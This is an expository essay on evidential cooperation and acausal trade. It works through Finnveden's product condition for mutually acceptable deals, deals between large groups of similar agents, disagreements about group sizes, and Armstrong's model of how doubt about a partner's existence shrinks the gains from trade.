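Hamilton's rule in biology is an inequality of the same form. As *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* presents it, natural selection favours cooperation if relatedness times benefit exceeds cost, where relatedness is the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the chance that a defector's partner does. Unlike c_AB, which describes what Alice believes, relatedness describes how individuals in a population are paired.

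The subtraction works only if Bob's help is worth the same to Alice whether or not she does her part. Treutlein ensures this by assuming that each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions, one from each agent. This assumption excludes some values, such as caring about the average happiness of everyone in the universe. Suppose it fails, and Bob's help would be worth $3 to Alice if she had kept her dollar but only $2.20 if she had paid it. She thinks he will help with probability 75% if she pays and 25% if she refuses. If she used either value for both cases, she would conclude that she should pay, because the 50-point increase in probability would be worth at least half of $2.20, or $1.10, which is more than the $1 cost. But with the correct value for each case, paying brings her an expected 0.75 × $2.20 − $1 = $0.65 and refusing brings her 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so she does better by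 refusing.

### Finding a transfer that both accept

The $1-for-$3 game has fixed terms, but in Finnveden's asymmetric game, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. Suppose each again has an influence of 0.5 over the other. If Bob transfers $1, Alice expects to lose 50 cents (0.5 × $1 − $1). She gains only if he transfers more than $2. Bob values the extra chance of receiving $5 at $2.50, so he will transfer any amount below that.

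| Bob transfers | Alice expects to gain | Bob expects to gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | −$0.50 | $1.50 |
| $2.00 | $0 | $0.50 |
| $2.10 | $0.05 | $0.40 |
| $2.33 | $0.17 | $0.17 |
| $2.40 | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| $2.50 | $0.25 | $0 |
| $5.00 | $1.50 | −$2.50 |

Any transfer strictly between $2 and $2.50 passes both tests. Finnveden suggests $2.33 as the most natural choice because it gives both parties the same expected gain, though $2.10 or $2.40 would pass the tests equally well.

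These gains are relative to staying out, and they are much smaller than what Alice and Bob would gain if both did their parts. With a payment of $2.33, Alice would then be $1.33 ahead and Bob $2.67 ahead. Bob's expected gain is still no larger than Alice's, because he gives up $2.33 for certain to raise his chance of receiving $5 by only 50 percentage points.

If a court ensured that neither Bob's transfer nor Alice's payment went through without the other, both would gain from any amount between $1 and $5, a much wider range. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) studies this kind of compensation, in which players sign binding contracts before they move. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 0 if they cooperate and −1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator −2. The contracts move one unit from a lone defector to the cooperator,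 so the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −1. Neither player can then do better by defecting, whatever the other does.

Keeping her dollar won't cause Bob to withhold his $2.33 from Alice, so a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) in her position would refuse to give up the dollar even if Bob were considering a transfer of $1,000.

If each party has an influence of c on the other, Alice needs to receive more than $1/c and Bob will send less than $5c. When c is 0.8, any payment between $1.25 and $4 is acceptable to both. When c falls to 1/√5, or about 0.447, no payment is.

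### The product condition

Finnveden generalizes this by letting Bob scale his contribution by any positive factor k. He then loses k × l_B, and Alice gains k × g_A. In the asymmetric game, if the basic contribution is a transfer of $1, then k is the number of dollars he sends. The two tests become

- k > l_A / (c_AB × g_A), for Alice
- k < c_BA × g_B / l_B, for Bob

Alice's test sets the least compensation she will accept, and Bob's sets a ceiling on what he will give. A suitable k exists exactly when the lower limit is below the upper one. Rearranged, that is Finnveden's condition:

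c_AB × c_BA × (g_A / l_B) × (g_B / l_A) > 1

The proof uses the ratio of discounted gain to loss in each test. Alice's ratio is k × c_AB × g_A / l_A, Bob's is c_BA × g_B / (k × l_B), and each accepts if his or her ratio is above 1. If some k satisfies both tests, the product of the two ratios is also above 1. k cancels in that product, which leaves the left side of the condition, so the left side is above 1.

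For the other direction, suppose the left side is P, where P is greater than 1. Raising k raises Alice's ratio and lowers Bob's, so some k makes them equal. Their product is still P, so at that k each ratio is the square root of P, which is greater than 1, and both accept.

In Finnveden's game, P is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 5 = 1.25. At a transfer of about $2.24, both players expect the same return, about $1.12 for every dollar given up. The upper limit on k is always P times the lower limit, so a larger P leaves more room for choosing terms. Here the limits are $2 and $2.50.

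The proof assumes that both influences are positive. If both were −0.8, the product in this game would be 3.2, but both players would refuse the deal.

Finnveden interprets g_B / l_A as Alice's *leverage* at helping Bob, meaning how much he gains per unit she loses, and g_A / l_B as Bob's leverage at helping her. High leverage can make up for low influence, and vice versa. In the asymmetric game, Alice has a leverage of 5 and Bob a leverage of 1. Leverage can be much higher when each party is well placed to do what the other wants. In Oesterheld's example, an agent who wants less suffering can give up one unit of good by her own standards to produce 100 by an art lover's. Suppose the art lover can give up one unit to produce 10 for her. An influence of 0.05 each way is enough, since 0.05 × 0.05 × 100 × 10 = 2.5, which is above 1. The art lover has to make between 2 and 5 times the basic contribution.

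We can multiply these figures together without knowing how a unit of art compares with a unit of relief from suffering. Suppose the art lover starts counting in tenths of a unit. The other agent's leverage rises from 100 to 1,000, because the art lover's gain is now 1,000 small units. The art lover's own leverage falls from 10 to 1, because the art lover now loses 10 small units by making a basic contribution. The product is 1,000 either way. Any change of scale cancels because g_A and l_A are both in Alice's units, and g_B and l_B are both in Bob's. Changing where a scale starts doesn't affect the product either, because gains and losses are differences.

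Alice and Bob can therefore know that an acceptable deal exists without comparing her utility with his. They would need that comparison to find the deal that gives each of them the same gain. Finnveden's $2.33 depends on measuring both gains in dollars.

### Changing the influence

With the leverages fixed at 5 and 1, the outcome depends on the product of the two influences.

| c_AB | c_BA | Product | Acceptable transfers |
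|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | $2.00 to $2.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.80 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.35 | $1.11 to $1.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.35 | $3.33 to $4.50 |

If Alice and Bob each have an influence of 0.4, Alice needs more than $2.50 and Bob will send less than $2. Changing k can't help, because any change that makes the deal better for one of them makes it worse for the other. If Alice's influence is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.3, a deal is possible, even though Bob thinks he has less influence than in the case that failed. Alice's high influence makes her willing to accept a small transfer, which is all Bob will send. If their influences are swapped, the product of the two is the same, but Bob has to send about three times as much.

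Strong influence on one side can't always make up for weakness on the other, because nobody's influence exceeds 1. In this game, each player's influence has to be more than 0.2 even if the other's is 1.

Compensation can also make a deal acceptable in the $1-for-$3 game. Suppose Alice's influence is 0.25 and Bob's is 0.6. If each pays $1, she expects to lose 25 cents and he expects to gain 80 cents, so she refuses. But both leverages are 3, and 0.25 × 0.6 × 3 × 3 = 1.35, which is more than 1, so some terms suit both. If Bob pays $1.50 to give her $4.50, she expects to gain 12.5 cents and he expects to gain 30 cents.

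The condition also helps assess DiGiovanni's doubt that agents with different values are much correlated. If the correlation is so weak that each of two parties has an influence of 0.05, the product of their leverages has to exceed 400. That isn't absurd for agents in very different worlds, but two people who can only exchange money could never reach it.

### When help cannot be scaled

The condition guarantees a deal only if Bob can choose any k he needs. If he has just $1.80, he can't send the $2 that Alice requires, although the product is still 1.25.

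One solution is for Alice to contribute less. Whether the deal passes the tests depends only on the relative size of the two contributions, so either side can adjust. Suppose she can pay 80 cents to give Bob $4. She now needs a transfer of more than $1.60, and he will send anything up to $2. If he sends his $1.80, she expects to gain 10 cents and he expects to gain 20.

If Alice can't split her dollar, she can use a lottery. She draws a number from 1 to 10 and pays if it is 8 or less, so she expects to spend 80 cents and Bob expects to receive $4 if she takes part. In Treutlein's model, agents can randomize like this, and the draws of distant agents are independent because they share no randomizing device. Alice's evidence about Bob comes from her decision to adopt the lottery, not from the number she draws.

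She does have to abide by the draw. If she draws a 3 and then reconsiders, she faces a certain loss of $1 in return for half of Bob's $1.80, and she will refuse. The deal therefore depends on Treutlein's assumption that agents can commit themselves to a compromise.

Lotteries also help when Bob's contribution is all or nothing. If he can only send $5, he can send it with a probability of 7 in 15, which is worth $2.33 on average. But a lottery can't make a contribution larger, because a probability can't exceed 1. If the most Bob can do for Alice is worth $1.80 to her, the deal is possible only if she scales down her own contribution.

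Having so many versions of the same deal is risky because the two parties may follow different ones. Alice paying $1 and Bob sending $2.33 passes both tests, and so does a half-size version in which she pays 50 cents and he sends $1.17. If she follows the first while he follows the second, she spends $1 for an expected return of 58 cents. Treutlein gives an example in which such a mismatch leaves one player worse off than with no deal. Two players get 1 unit each if both follow a version in which each favours herself, and also if both follow a version in which each divides her benefits equally. If one follows the first version and the other follows the second, they get 2.5 and −0.5.

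In Finnveden's game, the players have a reason to prefer the full-size version, since the half-size one halves both players' gains. Treutlein expects ambiguity that is harder to resolve to be rare. It arises only if both players can trade one party's utility for the other's at a constant rate over some range, and the two rates are exactly equal. Even then, one version may stand out as simpler than the others, as equal division does in the example.

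Finnveden assumes constant rates, with k multiplying Bob's loss and Alice's benefit by the same factor, as with money. But an agent who has been pursuing only her own goals can often begin to help others while giving up very little. Treutlein notes that if the possible trade-offs form a smooth curve, her marginal loss is zero when she starts to help.

One of Treutlein's examples shows the effect. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on their own goals or the other's. A unit spent on Alice's goals always gives her one unit of utility. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so when either person spends r units on them, that spending gives Bob √(2r) units of utility. Suppose each has an influence of 0.2. The table applies the two tests to three possible contributions by Alice.

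| Alice spends on Bob's goals | Bob gains | Bob's gain × 0.2 | Alice needs more than | Cost to Bob of giving that much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 10 | he has only 5 |

The smallest deal works because Bob would give up 0.03 for something he values at 0.04. The next smallest fails badly. So if returns diminish, two agents whose deal fails the product condition may still be able to make a smaller one, though it may not be worth much. Treutlein adds that hardly any trade is possible if the trade-offs worsen quickly as the players begin to help each other.

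### When the terms affect the influence

So far, Alice's influence has stayed at 0.5 whatever Bob was supposed to send, which may be unrealistic. Her paying a dollar seems good evidence that someone like her would do something comparable, but weaker evidence that Bob would accept terms much less favourable than hers. In a more careful derivation, Finnveden defines the two influences only for deals that both agents see as fair and mutually beneficial.

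If influence depends on the terms, a product above 1 no longer guarantees a deal. Suppose Alice and Bob think Bob should pay $3, because each would then be $2 ahead if both did their parts. Each has an influence of 0.5 if the payment is at least $2.60, but only 0.4 if it is smaller, because they consider smaller payments unfair. At $3 the product is 1.25, but Bob refuses to pay that, or even $2.60, because the deal is worth only $2.50 to him. Below $2.60 the product is 0.8, so no payment satisfies both. They therefore make no deal, even though the product is above 1 at the payment they consider fair.

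Finnveden's joint-policy procedure is partly a response to this problem, since Alice's choice is supposed to be evidence that Bob will follow the procedure, whatever sum it assigns him. This seems right when the possible sums differ only a little, like $2.10 and $2.40. It is less convincing when the procedure leaves one side with almost nothing, because that side has the most to gain by looking for another scheme.

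Deals near the edge of the acceptable range also fail more easily. At $2.49, Bob expects to gain one cent, and he will refuse if his influence falls from 0.5 to 0.497. At $2.24, where both players have the same ratio of gain to loss, either player's influence can fall to about 0.447 before that player refuses.

### Acceptable and beneficial deals

A deal is acceptable if each side has reason to join, given what it believes, but the deal may still turn out badly. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob will certainly send nothing if she refuses and has a 50% chance of sending $2.33 if she pays $1. She should pay, but half the time she will get nothing back. Raising Bob's transfer makes the gamble more attractive to her without making him any more likely to send it.

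A deal can also be beneficial without being acceptable. A $3 transfer would leave both players $2 ahead if both did their parts, but with an influence of 0.5, Bob should refuse. The players could get those gains with an enforceable contract, but without one they can reach only deals for which both influences are strong enough.

Alice may also accept because she has misjudged Bob. She thinks $2.33 is acceptable to him because she assumes he estimates his influence over her at 0.5. If he actually estimates it at 0.4, he will send no more than $2, so he rejects the deal and she loses a dollar, even though she followed her test correctly. Her mistake was about what Bob believed. If Soto is right that such estimates may have no correct value, neither of them need have made an error about the influence itself.

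Economists have a related worry about ordinary trade under uncertainty. *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) points out that people who trade because their tastes differ can't be wrong about their tastes, but if they trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. The paper therefore proposes a stricter standard, by which a trade is an improvement only if everyone prefers it and everyone would be right to prefer it given some single set of beliefs.

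Finnveden's $2.33 deal meets this standard because both players would expect to gain if they both believed that both would do their parts. But two agents can also pass the acceptance tests with a deal that doesn't meet the standard. Suppose Alice can spend $1 on a project that gives Bob $2 if a physics theory is true and nothing otherwise. Bob can spend $1 on a project that gives Alice $2 if the theory is false and nothing otherwise. Bob is 90% confident that the theory is true, and Alice is 90% confident that it is false. With an influence of 0.6, each expects to gain 0.6 × 0.9 × $2 − $1 = $0.08, so both accept.

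If both then do their parts, one ends up $1 ahead and the other $1 behind. Even if each were certain that the other would cooperate, the theory would have to be more than 50% likely to be true and also more than 50% likely to be false for both to expect a gain. By the standard of Gilboa and colleagues, Alice and Bob have made a bet about physics, and the fact that both accept it is no evidence that both will be better off.

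## Deals between large groups of similar agents

In the two-party tests, Alice discounts what she hopes to gain but counts her own loss in full. But if the universe contains many agents who share her values and reason roughly as she does, her following a deal is evidence that they follow it too. She cares about their losses as much as her own, so most of the loss she has to count is theirs.

Finnveden gives an example with two agents in different worlds. Alice wants only paperclips, and in her world a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Bob wants only staples, and in his world both cost $6. Each agent thinks that following a deal between them makes the other 10 percentage points more likely to follow it.

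If Alice and Bob are alone in the universe, they can't trade. The product of their influences and leverages is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, far short of 1. Alice would need Bob to make more than 10 paperclips for every one she gives up, but he would make fewer than 0.6.

Suppose a million paperclip makers are in Alice's position and a million staple makers are in Bob's. Everyone has an influence of 0.1 over each member of the other group, as before, and 0.2 over each other member of their own group. Under the proposed deal, every paperclip maker gives up one paperclip to make six staples, and every staple maker gives up 2.5 staples to make 2.5 paperclips.

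If Alice follows the deal, she should expect about 200,000 more paperclip makers to follow it, so that together they lose 200,001 paperclips. She should also expect 100,000 more staple makers to follow it, which gains 250,000 paperclips. Bob should expect a loss of 500,000 staples and a gain of 600,000. Both accept, although neither has any more influence over an individual member of the other group than before.

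The lone Alice was in effect a group of one, so her influence over her own group was 1. In the large group it is only 0.2, so she expects a much smaller share of her side to give something up. Greater influence within a group makes a deal less attractive. If all the paperclip makers were certain to choose alike, and all the staple makers too, the product would return to 0.06.

### The condition for groups

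Let n_A be the number of agents with Alice's values and n_B the number with Bob's. As before, c_AB is Alice's influence over each member of Bob's group, and c_AA is her influence over each other member of her own. Bob's figures are c_BA and c_BB. If the groups are so large that one member's own loss is negligible, the two tests are

- Alice accepts if n_B × c_AB × g_A > n_A × c_AA × l_A
- Bob accepts if n_A × c_BA × g_B > n_B × c_BB × l_B

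If the staple makers can scale their contribution by k, these become limits on k:

- k > (n_A / n_B) × (c_AA × l_A) / (c_AB × g_A), for Alice
- k < (n_A / n_B) × (c_BA × g_B) / (c_BB × l_B), for Bob

Some k satisfies both when the lower limit is below the upper one. Both limits contain n_A / n_B, so the numbers cancel, and what remains is Finnveden's condition for groups:

(c_AB × c_BA) / (c_AA × c_BB) × (g_A × g_B) / (l_A × l_B) > 1

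The first fraction, the *influence ratio*, compares influence between the groups with influence inside them. The second is the product of the leverages, as in the two-party condition. For the paperclip and staple makers, the influence ratio is 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25 and the product of the leverages is 6. Multiplying the two gives 1.5, so a deal exists.

The derivation assumes that all paperclip makers are identical to one another in every respect that enters the formula, including their beliefs about their influence, and that the same is true of all staple makers. It also assumes that all of this is common knowledge. Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation would survive a lot of variation and uncertainty, but expects both to make fair deals harder to find.

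Smaller groups need one correction, since Alice's own loss is no longer negligible. She can average her influence over all the paperclip makers including herself, counting her influence over herself as 1. In a group of n, that average is (0.2 × (n − 1) + 1) / n. (Finnveden's footnote on this point omits the division by n.)

| Members in each group | Average influence within the group | Product |
|---|---|---|
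| 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| 18 | 0.244 | 1.004 |
| 100 | 0.208 | 1.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 1.50 |

So 18 members on each side are enough.

Another consequence is that the condition depends only on relative influence. This matters more for trade with distant strangers, over whom anyone's influence is probably tiny. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an influence of 0.0001 over every member of the other's group and 0.0002 over every member of their own. The influence ratio is still 0.25 and the deal still exists, provided each group has more than about 22,000 members. A lone pair with an influence of 0.0001 over each other would need leverages whose product exceeds 100 million.

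### How numbers set the price

Group size cancels out of the question of whether a deal exists, but it stays in the limits on k.

| Staple makers per paperclip maker | Acceptable k |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 1 | 2 to 3 |
| 0.1 | 20 to 30 |

If there are ten times as many staple makers, each has to do only a tenth as much. In every row, the staple makers collectively make between two and three paperclips for each one the paperclip makers collectively give up.

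A very small group can run out of capacity, though. Suppose everyone has $600 to spend, so that Bob can make at most 100 paperclips. If there are ten paperclip makers for every staple maker and k is 25, each paperclip maker can give up only 4 of her 100 paperclips before the staple makers have nothing more to offer. At a million to one, there would still be a deal, but Alice would give up only a tiny fraction of a paperclip. Treutlein observes that the gains from trade are the same whether a type of agent can do little for others or is thought to be rare.

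Treutlein also gives an example with unequal groups and diminishing returns. Three quarters of all agents hold one set of values, and the rest hold another. If everyone pursues only their own values, the larger group gets 0.75 and the smaller gets 0.25, each on its own scale. Under the bargaining rule Treutlein favours, with the groups weighted by size, they get about 0.92 and 0.39. The larger group gains about 23% and the smaller about 56%. If the groups were the same size, each would go from 0.5 to about 0.71.

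This reasoning assumes that agents fall into groups with shared values. If values vary so much that there are about as many types as agents, few or no other agents share Alice's values, and she can't treat her own loss as negligible. Treutlein thinks such a universe might resemble a game with only a few players.

### A dilemma that more players solve

Another example in Treutlein's paper shows the effect of numbers when two types of player have equal ability. A player who cooperates produces 2 units of utility for every player of either type, including herself. A player who doesn't cooperate produces 3 units for every player of her own type and nothing for the other type. Alice knows her own type and thinks each other player is equally likely to be either type.

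Suppose the correlation is as favourable as it could be, so that either everyone cooperates or nobody does.

| Other players | Alice expects if all cooperate | Alice expects if none do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 22 | 18 |

With one other player, cooperation loses even though Alice is certain that the other will match her. She gets 2 from herself and 2 from the other player if both cooperate. If neither does, she gets 3 from herself and a 50% chance of another 3. With ten others, cooperation gives her 2 + 10 × 2 = 22, and its absence gives her 3 + 10 × 1.5 = 18. (Treutlein's text speaks of ten players in all, but the figures fit eleven.)

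Alice's certainty about her own type undermines a deal when there are few players. With one other player, she expects 1.5 players of her own type, counting herself, and 0.5 of the other, a ratio of three to one. If the other player is of the opposite type, they expect the reverse ratio. With ten others, Alice expects 6 players of her own type and 5 of the other, so her own presence has little effect on the ratio.

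Alice can have reason to cooperate even if the correlation between the types is less than perfect. Treutlein assumes that players of the same type always act alike, so when Alice cooperates, her side loses 6 × 1 = 6 units. The other side's cooperation would bring her 5 × 2 = 10 units, so she should cooperate if her influence over the other type is above 6/10, or 0.6. In a very large population, the threshold falls to 0.5. The condition for groups gives the same threshold when influence within each group is 1 and each side has a leverage of 2.

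### Why the influence ratio should be below 1

Finnveden expects the influence ratio to be less than 1 in all reasonable situations. The ratio is c_AB / c_AA multiplied by c_BA / c_BB, and each of these fractions is probably below 1, because agents generally have more influence over those who resemble them more closely. If so, the ratio makes deals harder to reach, and leverages that multiply to only slightly more than 1 won't support a deal unless the two groups are almost perfectly correlated.

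One of the fractions can exceed 1. Finnveden imagines someone who favours EDT and thinks that few agents before advanced AI share that view, though many AI systems will. Suppose 10% of the early agents and 60% of the AI systems follow EDT and all make the same choice, while everyone else's choice is independent of theirs. An early follower of EDT then has an influence of 0.6 over the AI systems and 0.1 over her own group, so her fraction is 0.6/0.1, or 6. An AI system that follows EDT has an influence of 0.1 over the early agents and 0.6 over its own group, so its fraction is one sixth. The product of the two fractions is 1, and it drops below 1 if resemblance across the groups is any weaker than resemblance within them.

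The two sides might also disagree about decision theory. Suppose paperclip makers estimate their influence at 0.4 over the other group and 0.8 within their own, while the more sceptical staple makers estimate theirs at 0.05 and 0.1. Alice, a paperclip maker, then thinks she has four times as much influence over staple makers as they think they have over one another. The ratio is still only (0.4 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.25, because the paperclip makers' high estimates appear in both the numerator and the denominator.

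Finnveden acknowledges that this is not a proof. The four influences describe the beliefs of different agents, and Finnveden has not worked out what conditions those beliefs must satisfy to keep the ratio below 1.

The ratio cannot exceed 1 if the agents share the same beliefs. If Alice and Bob each either follow the deal or don't, Alice's influence over Bob equals the covariance of their choices divided by the variance of hers. When all four influences come from the same probability distribution, and it treats the members of each group alike, the variances cancel. For large groups, the ratio is then the square of the correlation between the share of paperclip makers who follow the deal and the share of staple makers who do, which cannot exceed 1. In Finnveden's example, the ratio of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

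Without shared beliefs there is no such guarantee. Suppose Alice thinks that she has an influence of 0.2 over staple makers but only 0.1 over other paperclip makers, while Bob thinks that he has an influence of 0.2 over paperclip makers but only 0.1 over other staple makers. Each view can be coherent if its holder believes that the *other* group's members are strongly correlated with one another. But the two views contradict each other, and the ratio is 4. Because of this disagreement, as in the wager on a physics theory, both could accept a deal with leverages that multiply to only 0.5. At least one side loses in such a deal even if everybody complies.

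### The objection from shared values

DiGiovanni's case against ECL is a reason to expect a low influence ratio. If agents are much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't, c_AB and c_BA are small compared with c_AA and c_BB. Since both cross-group terms are smaller, the ratio falls with the square of the cross-group influence. The table keeps influence within each group at 0.2.

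| Influence across groups | Influence ratio | Leverages must multiply to more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.0625 | 16 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 400 |

The paperclip and staple deal, in which the leverages multiply to 6, fails if influence across the groups is below about 0.082. DiGiovanni applies the objection to humans and early AI systems, and probably to advanced superintelligences. DiGiovanni writes in a note linking to the argument that it "basically holds up", but does not consider the subject very important.

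*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, a post that defers to DiGiovanni's version as better, gives reasons for expecting such a pattern. Alice's choice is evidence about a stranger's only if both accept a suitable decision theory, process information in similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence. The post argues that this combination is very demanding. A person may respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or who presents it, so even two versions of Alice on different days may not be linked. Any agents who meet all the conditions probably have a common origin with her, just as two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related. A common origin would tend to give them her values too.

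The fragility of the link supports this objection less than it seems to. If moods and accidents weaken Alice's connections to other paperclip makers and to staple makers by the same proportion, the ratio of her influence on the two groups doesn't change. The objection therefore also needs the claim about origins. The comparison with animals only partly helps here, because unrelated lineages have often evolved the same solution to a simple problem, such as wings for flight. How much weight the claim deserves depends on whether deciding to cooperate is more like having a particular animal's whole anatomy or more like having wings. Origins hardly matter in Hofstadter's example of two schoolchildren who get the same answer to a division problem.

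Treutlein's model can accommodate the objection but doesn't settle it. It divides each type into agents who share a decision procedure and agents whose choices are independent of theirs. In a large population, it doesn't matter if the second kind is common, as long as it is equally common among all types. But an agent may be confident that others of her own type share her procedure and sceptical that other types do. This is equivalent to believing that the other types are rarer than they are, so she can expect less from trading with them.

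Defenders of ECL reply that the relevant decision is more abstract than the objection supposes. Agents with any values can commit once and for all to benefit the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way, just as they can all use Finnveden's joint-policy procedure. If Alice is choosing at that level, her influence over staple makers may be close to her influence over paperclip makers.

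The reply depends on Alice being able to bind her later self. Suppose her commitment is only an intention, and she later has to choose whether a machine makes six staples or one paperclip. Her choice is evidence about what others do in similar concrete choices, and by then she knows that her own values alone would favour the paperclip. It is unclear whether making the staples is also evidence about whether others adopted the abstract commitment. She could try to strengthen her commitment, for instance by spending time with people who have different values, but the more specific her method, the fewer strangers face the same decision. Treutlein's model avoids this problem by assuming that agents can commit to a compromise. For agents like humans, who can't reliably do that, the objection still largely holds.

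Large numbers of agents also help less than one might hope. The post acknowledges in a footnote that the gains could be large even if very few of the agents linked to Alice have different values, since the total number might be enormous or infinite. But multiplying the size of both groups by a million does not affect whether a deal meets Finnveden's condition, because it multiplies the expected losses as well as the expected gains. Large gains are more plausible when returns diminish, since a small deal can then be worthwhile despite a low influence ratio, and repeating it across an enormous population may be worth a lot in absolute terms.

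High leverage is the other way to make a deal between large groups possible. If the groups have the leverages of the suffering reducer and the art lover, which multiply to 1,000, a deal exists when influence across the groups is more than about a thirtieth of influence within them.

Alice would still have to know whom to help. The post argues that the linked agents with foreign values came to reason as she does by some narrow path, so they aren't a representative sample of everyone willing to cooperate acausally, and she has little idea what they want. Even if the average stranger who cooperates wants staples, the strangers she can influence may want something else. She would then be making staples for agents whose choices aren't linked to hers. She could in principle learn what the linked agents want by simulating how they came to their values, but the post suggests that the gains probably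 wouldn't justify the effort.

### Disagreement about numbers

Group size cancels only if the two sides agree on the ratio n_A / n_B. Otherwise, each side's limit on k contains its own estimate of the ratio, and the left side of the condition must be multiplied by Bob's estimate and divided by Alice's.

Suppose Alice believes that paperclip makers are twice as common as staple makers, and Bob believes the reverse. Alice expects relatively few staple makers to contribute, so she needs each of them to make more than 4 paperclips for every one she gives up. Bob expects relatively few paperclip makers to contribute, so he will make fewer than 1.5. The product has fallen from 1.5 to 0.375. The deal fails even if each side overestimates its own relative numbers by only about 23%.

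Disagreement can also make a deal possible, though Finnveden thinks this is rarer. If influence across the groups were only 0.05, the product would be 0.375 and the parties couldn't trade. But if each side thought the *other* was twice as common, any k between 2 and 3 would satisfy both.

Finnveden points out that the harmful kind of disagreement could arise even between agents who reason correctly, because each may take its own existence as evidence that its kind is common. Suppose everyone starts out thinking that two universes are equally likely. One contains 2 million paperclip makers and 1 million staple makers, and the other contains 1 million paperclip makers and 2 million staple makers. Alice finds that she is a paperclip maker. That is twice as likely in the first universe, so she now gives it a probability of two thirds. She expects about 1.67 million paperclip makers and 1.33 million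 staple makers, and needs k to be above 2.5. Bob, by the same reasoning, expects more staple makers and will accept only a k below 2.4, so they can't agree.

The small version of Treutlein's dilemma fails for a similar reason, but adding players fixes it because each player's type is independent of the others', so Alice's type gives her no evidence about anyone else. Here, her type is evidence about the make-up of the whole universe, so the disagreement remains however large both groups are. Treutlein's model does at least assume that agents share the same starting beliefs. Treutlein warns that without this assumption, the gains from trade could shrink further, or the analysis might break down completely.

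It is doubtful that Alice should update in this way, because she already counts how many paperclip makers in each universe would follow the deal along with her. If she also gives more weight to a universe because it contains more paperclip makers, she counts them twice. For example, if Alice follows a deal with k = 2.25, the average gain is 337,500 paperclips and the average loss is 300,000, using the probabilities she initially gave the two universes. If she updates, she rejects this deal, and so do the paperclip makers who reason like her, which leaves fewer paperclips on average under the probabilities they all started with.

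Treutlein evaluates deals after agents have learned their own types, because that allows for differences in belief, but leaves open whether agents should update on this knowledge. An updateless agent would not update on it. If neither Alice nor Bob updates, the acceptable range for k is again 2 to 3. If only Bob updates, and Alice knows this, they can still agree on any k between 2 and 2.4.

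## How doubt about the other party shrinks the gains

In most of the deals above, Alice knew that Bob existed and what he wanted. Stuart Armstrong drops both assumptions in a 2017 series of LessWrong posts. He imagines separate rooms, each of which may or may not contain an agent. An agent can act only in its own room, where it can give up some of its own utility to raise someone else's. The agents never meet, and they may not know how many rooms there are, which are occupied, or what the occupants want.

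To keep the model simple, Armstrong takes everyone's utility numbers at face value and calls a deal fair if both sides gain equally, each by its own measure. Which deals count as fair therefore depends on the units chosen for each side's utility. Armstrong also rules out deals that agents might have made before they knew who they would be.

Suppose there are two rooms, with Alice in one and Bob in the other. Once Alice has raised Bob's utility by x, raising it further lowers her own by x per unit, so giving him x lowers hers by x²/2 in total. The same is true for Bob, and if both exist, each does whatever the other does. If both are sure that the other exists, they should keep giving until they would lose as much by giving another unit as they would gain from the unit they get in return, which happens at x = 1. Each loses 1/2 by giving and receives 1, for a net gain of 1/2.

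Now suppose each thinks that the other exists with probability q. Alice bears her cost whether or not Bob exists, but she receives his help only if he does. If the deal is for each to give x, she expects to gain qx − x²/2, which is highest when x = q. She therefore gives q and expects q² in return, for an expected net gain of q²/2.

| Probability that the other exists | Each gives | Cost | Expected return | Expected gain | Expected gain if each still gave 1 |
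|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.031 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.4 |

Halving the probability cuts the gain to a quarter. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". Alice is less likely to get anything back, and anything she does get is smaller, because Bob has the same doubts about her and gives less. They have to cut back because, as the last column shows, a 50% doubt would wipe out the whole gain if they kept to the terms that suit two agents who are certain of each other.

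The exact square comes from the cost formula, which Armstrong concedes in another LessWrong post is unrealistic. If the cost per unit rises as x² instead of x, the gain falls as q^1.5, and if it rises as √x, the gain falls as q³. The gain falls faster than q in every such case, because a lower q reduces both the size of the gifts and the chance of receiving one.

Doubt about whether Bob exists has the same effect as weak influence over him. Suppose Alice thinks he exists with probability 0.5 and that, if he does, her following the deal makes him 40 percentage points more likely to follow it. Her overall influence is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If Bob thinks the same about her, each should give 0.2 and expect to gain 0.02, a twenty-fifth of what they would gain under certainty.

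Having more potential partners can make up for some of this loss. If Alice helps each partner by separate means, her gains from them add up. With ten partners who certainly exist, she gains 10 × 0.5 = 5. With twenty who each exist with probability 0.5, she gains only 20 × 0.125 = 2.5, although the expected number of partners is still ten. The total is lower because she now uses resources to help agents who may not exist, and those who do exist give her less.

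### Types and beliefs

Treutlein models agents' beliefs about a whole population, rather than about whether one particular stranger exists. An agent's *type* is its values together with its circumstances, such as its resources and whose goals it is well placed to serve. Everyone starts with the same probabilities for the types of all the agents. Each agent then learns its own type and revises those probabilities to form its *posterior belief* about the others. P(t′ | t) is the probability that an agent of type t assigns to any other given agent being of type t′.

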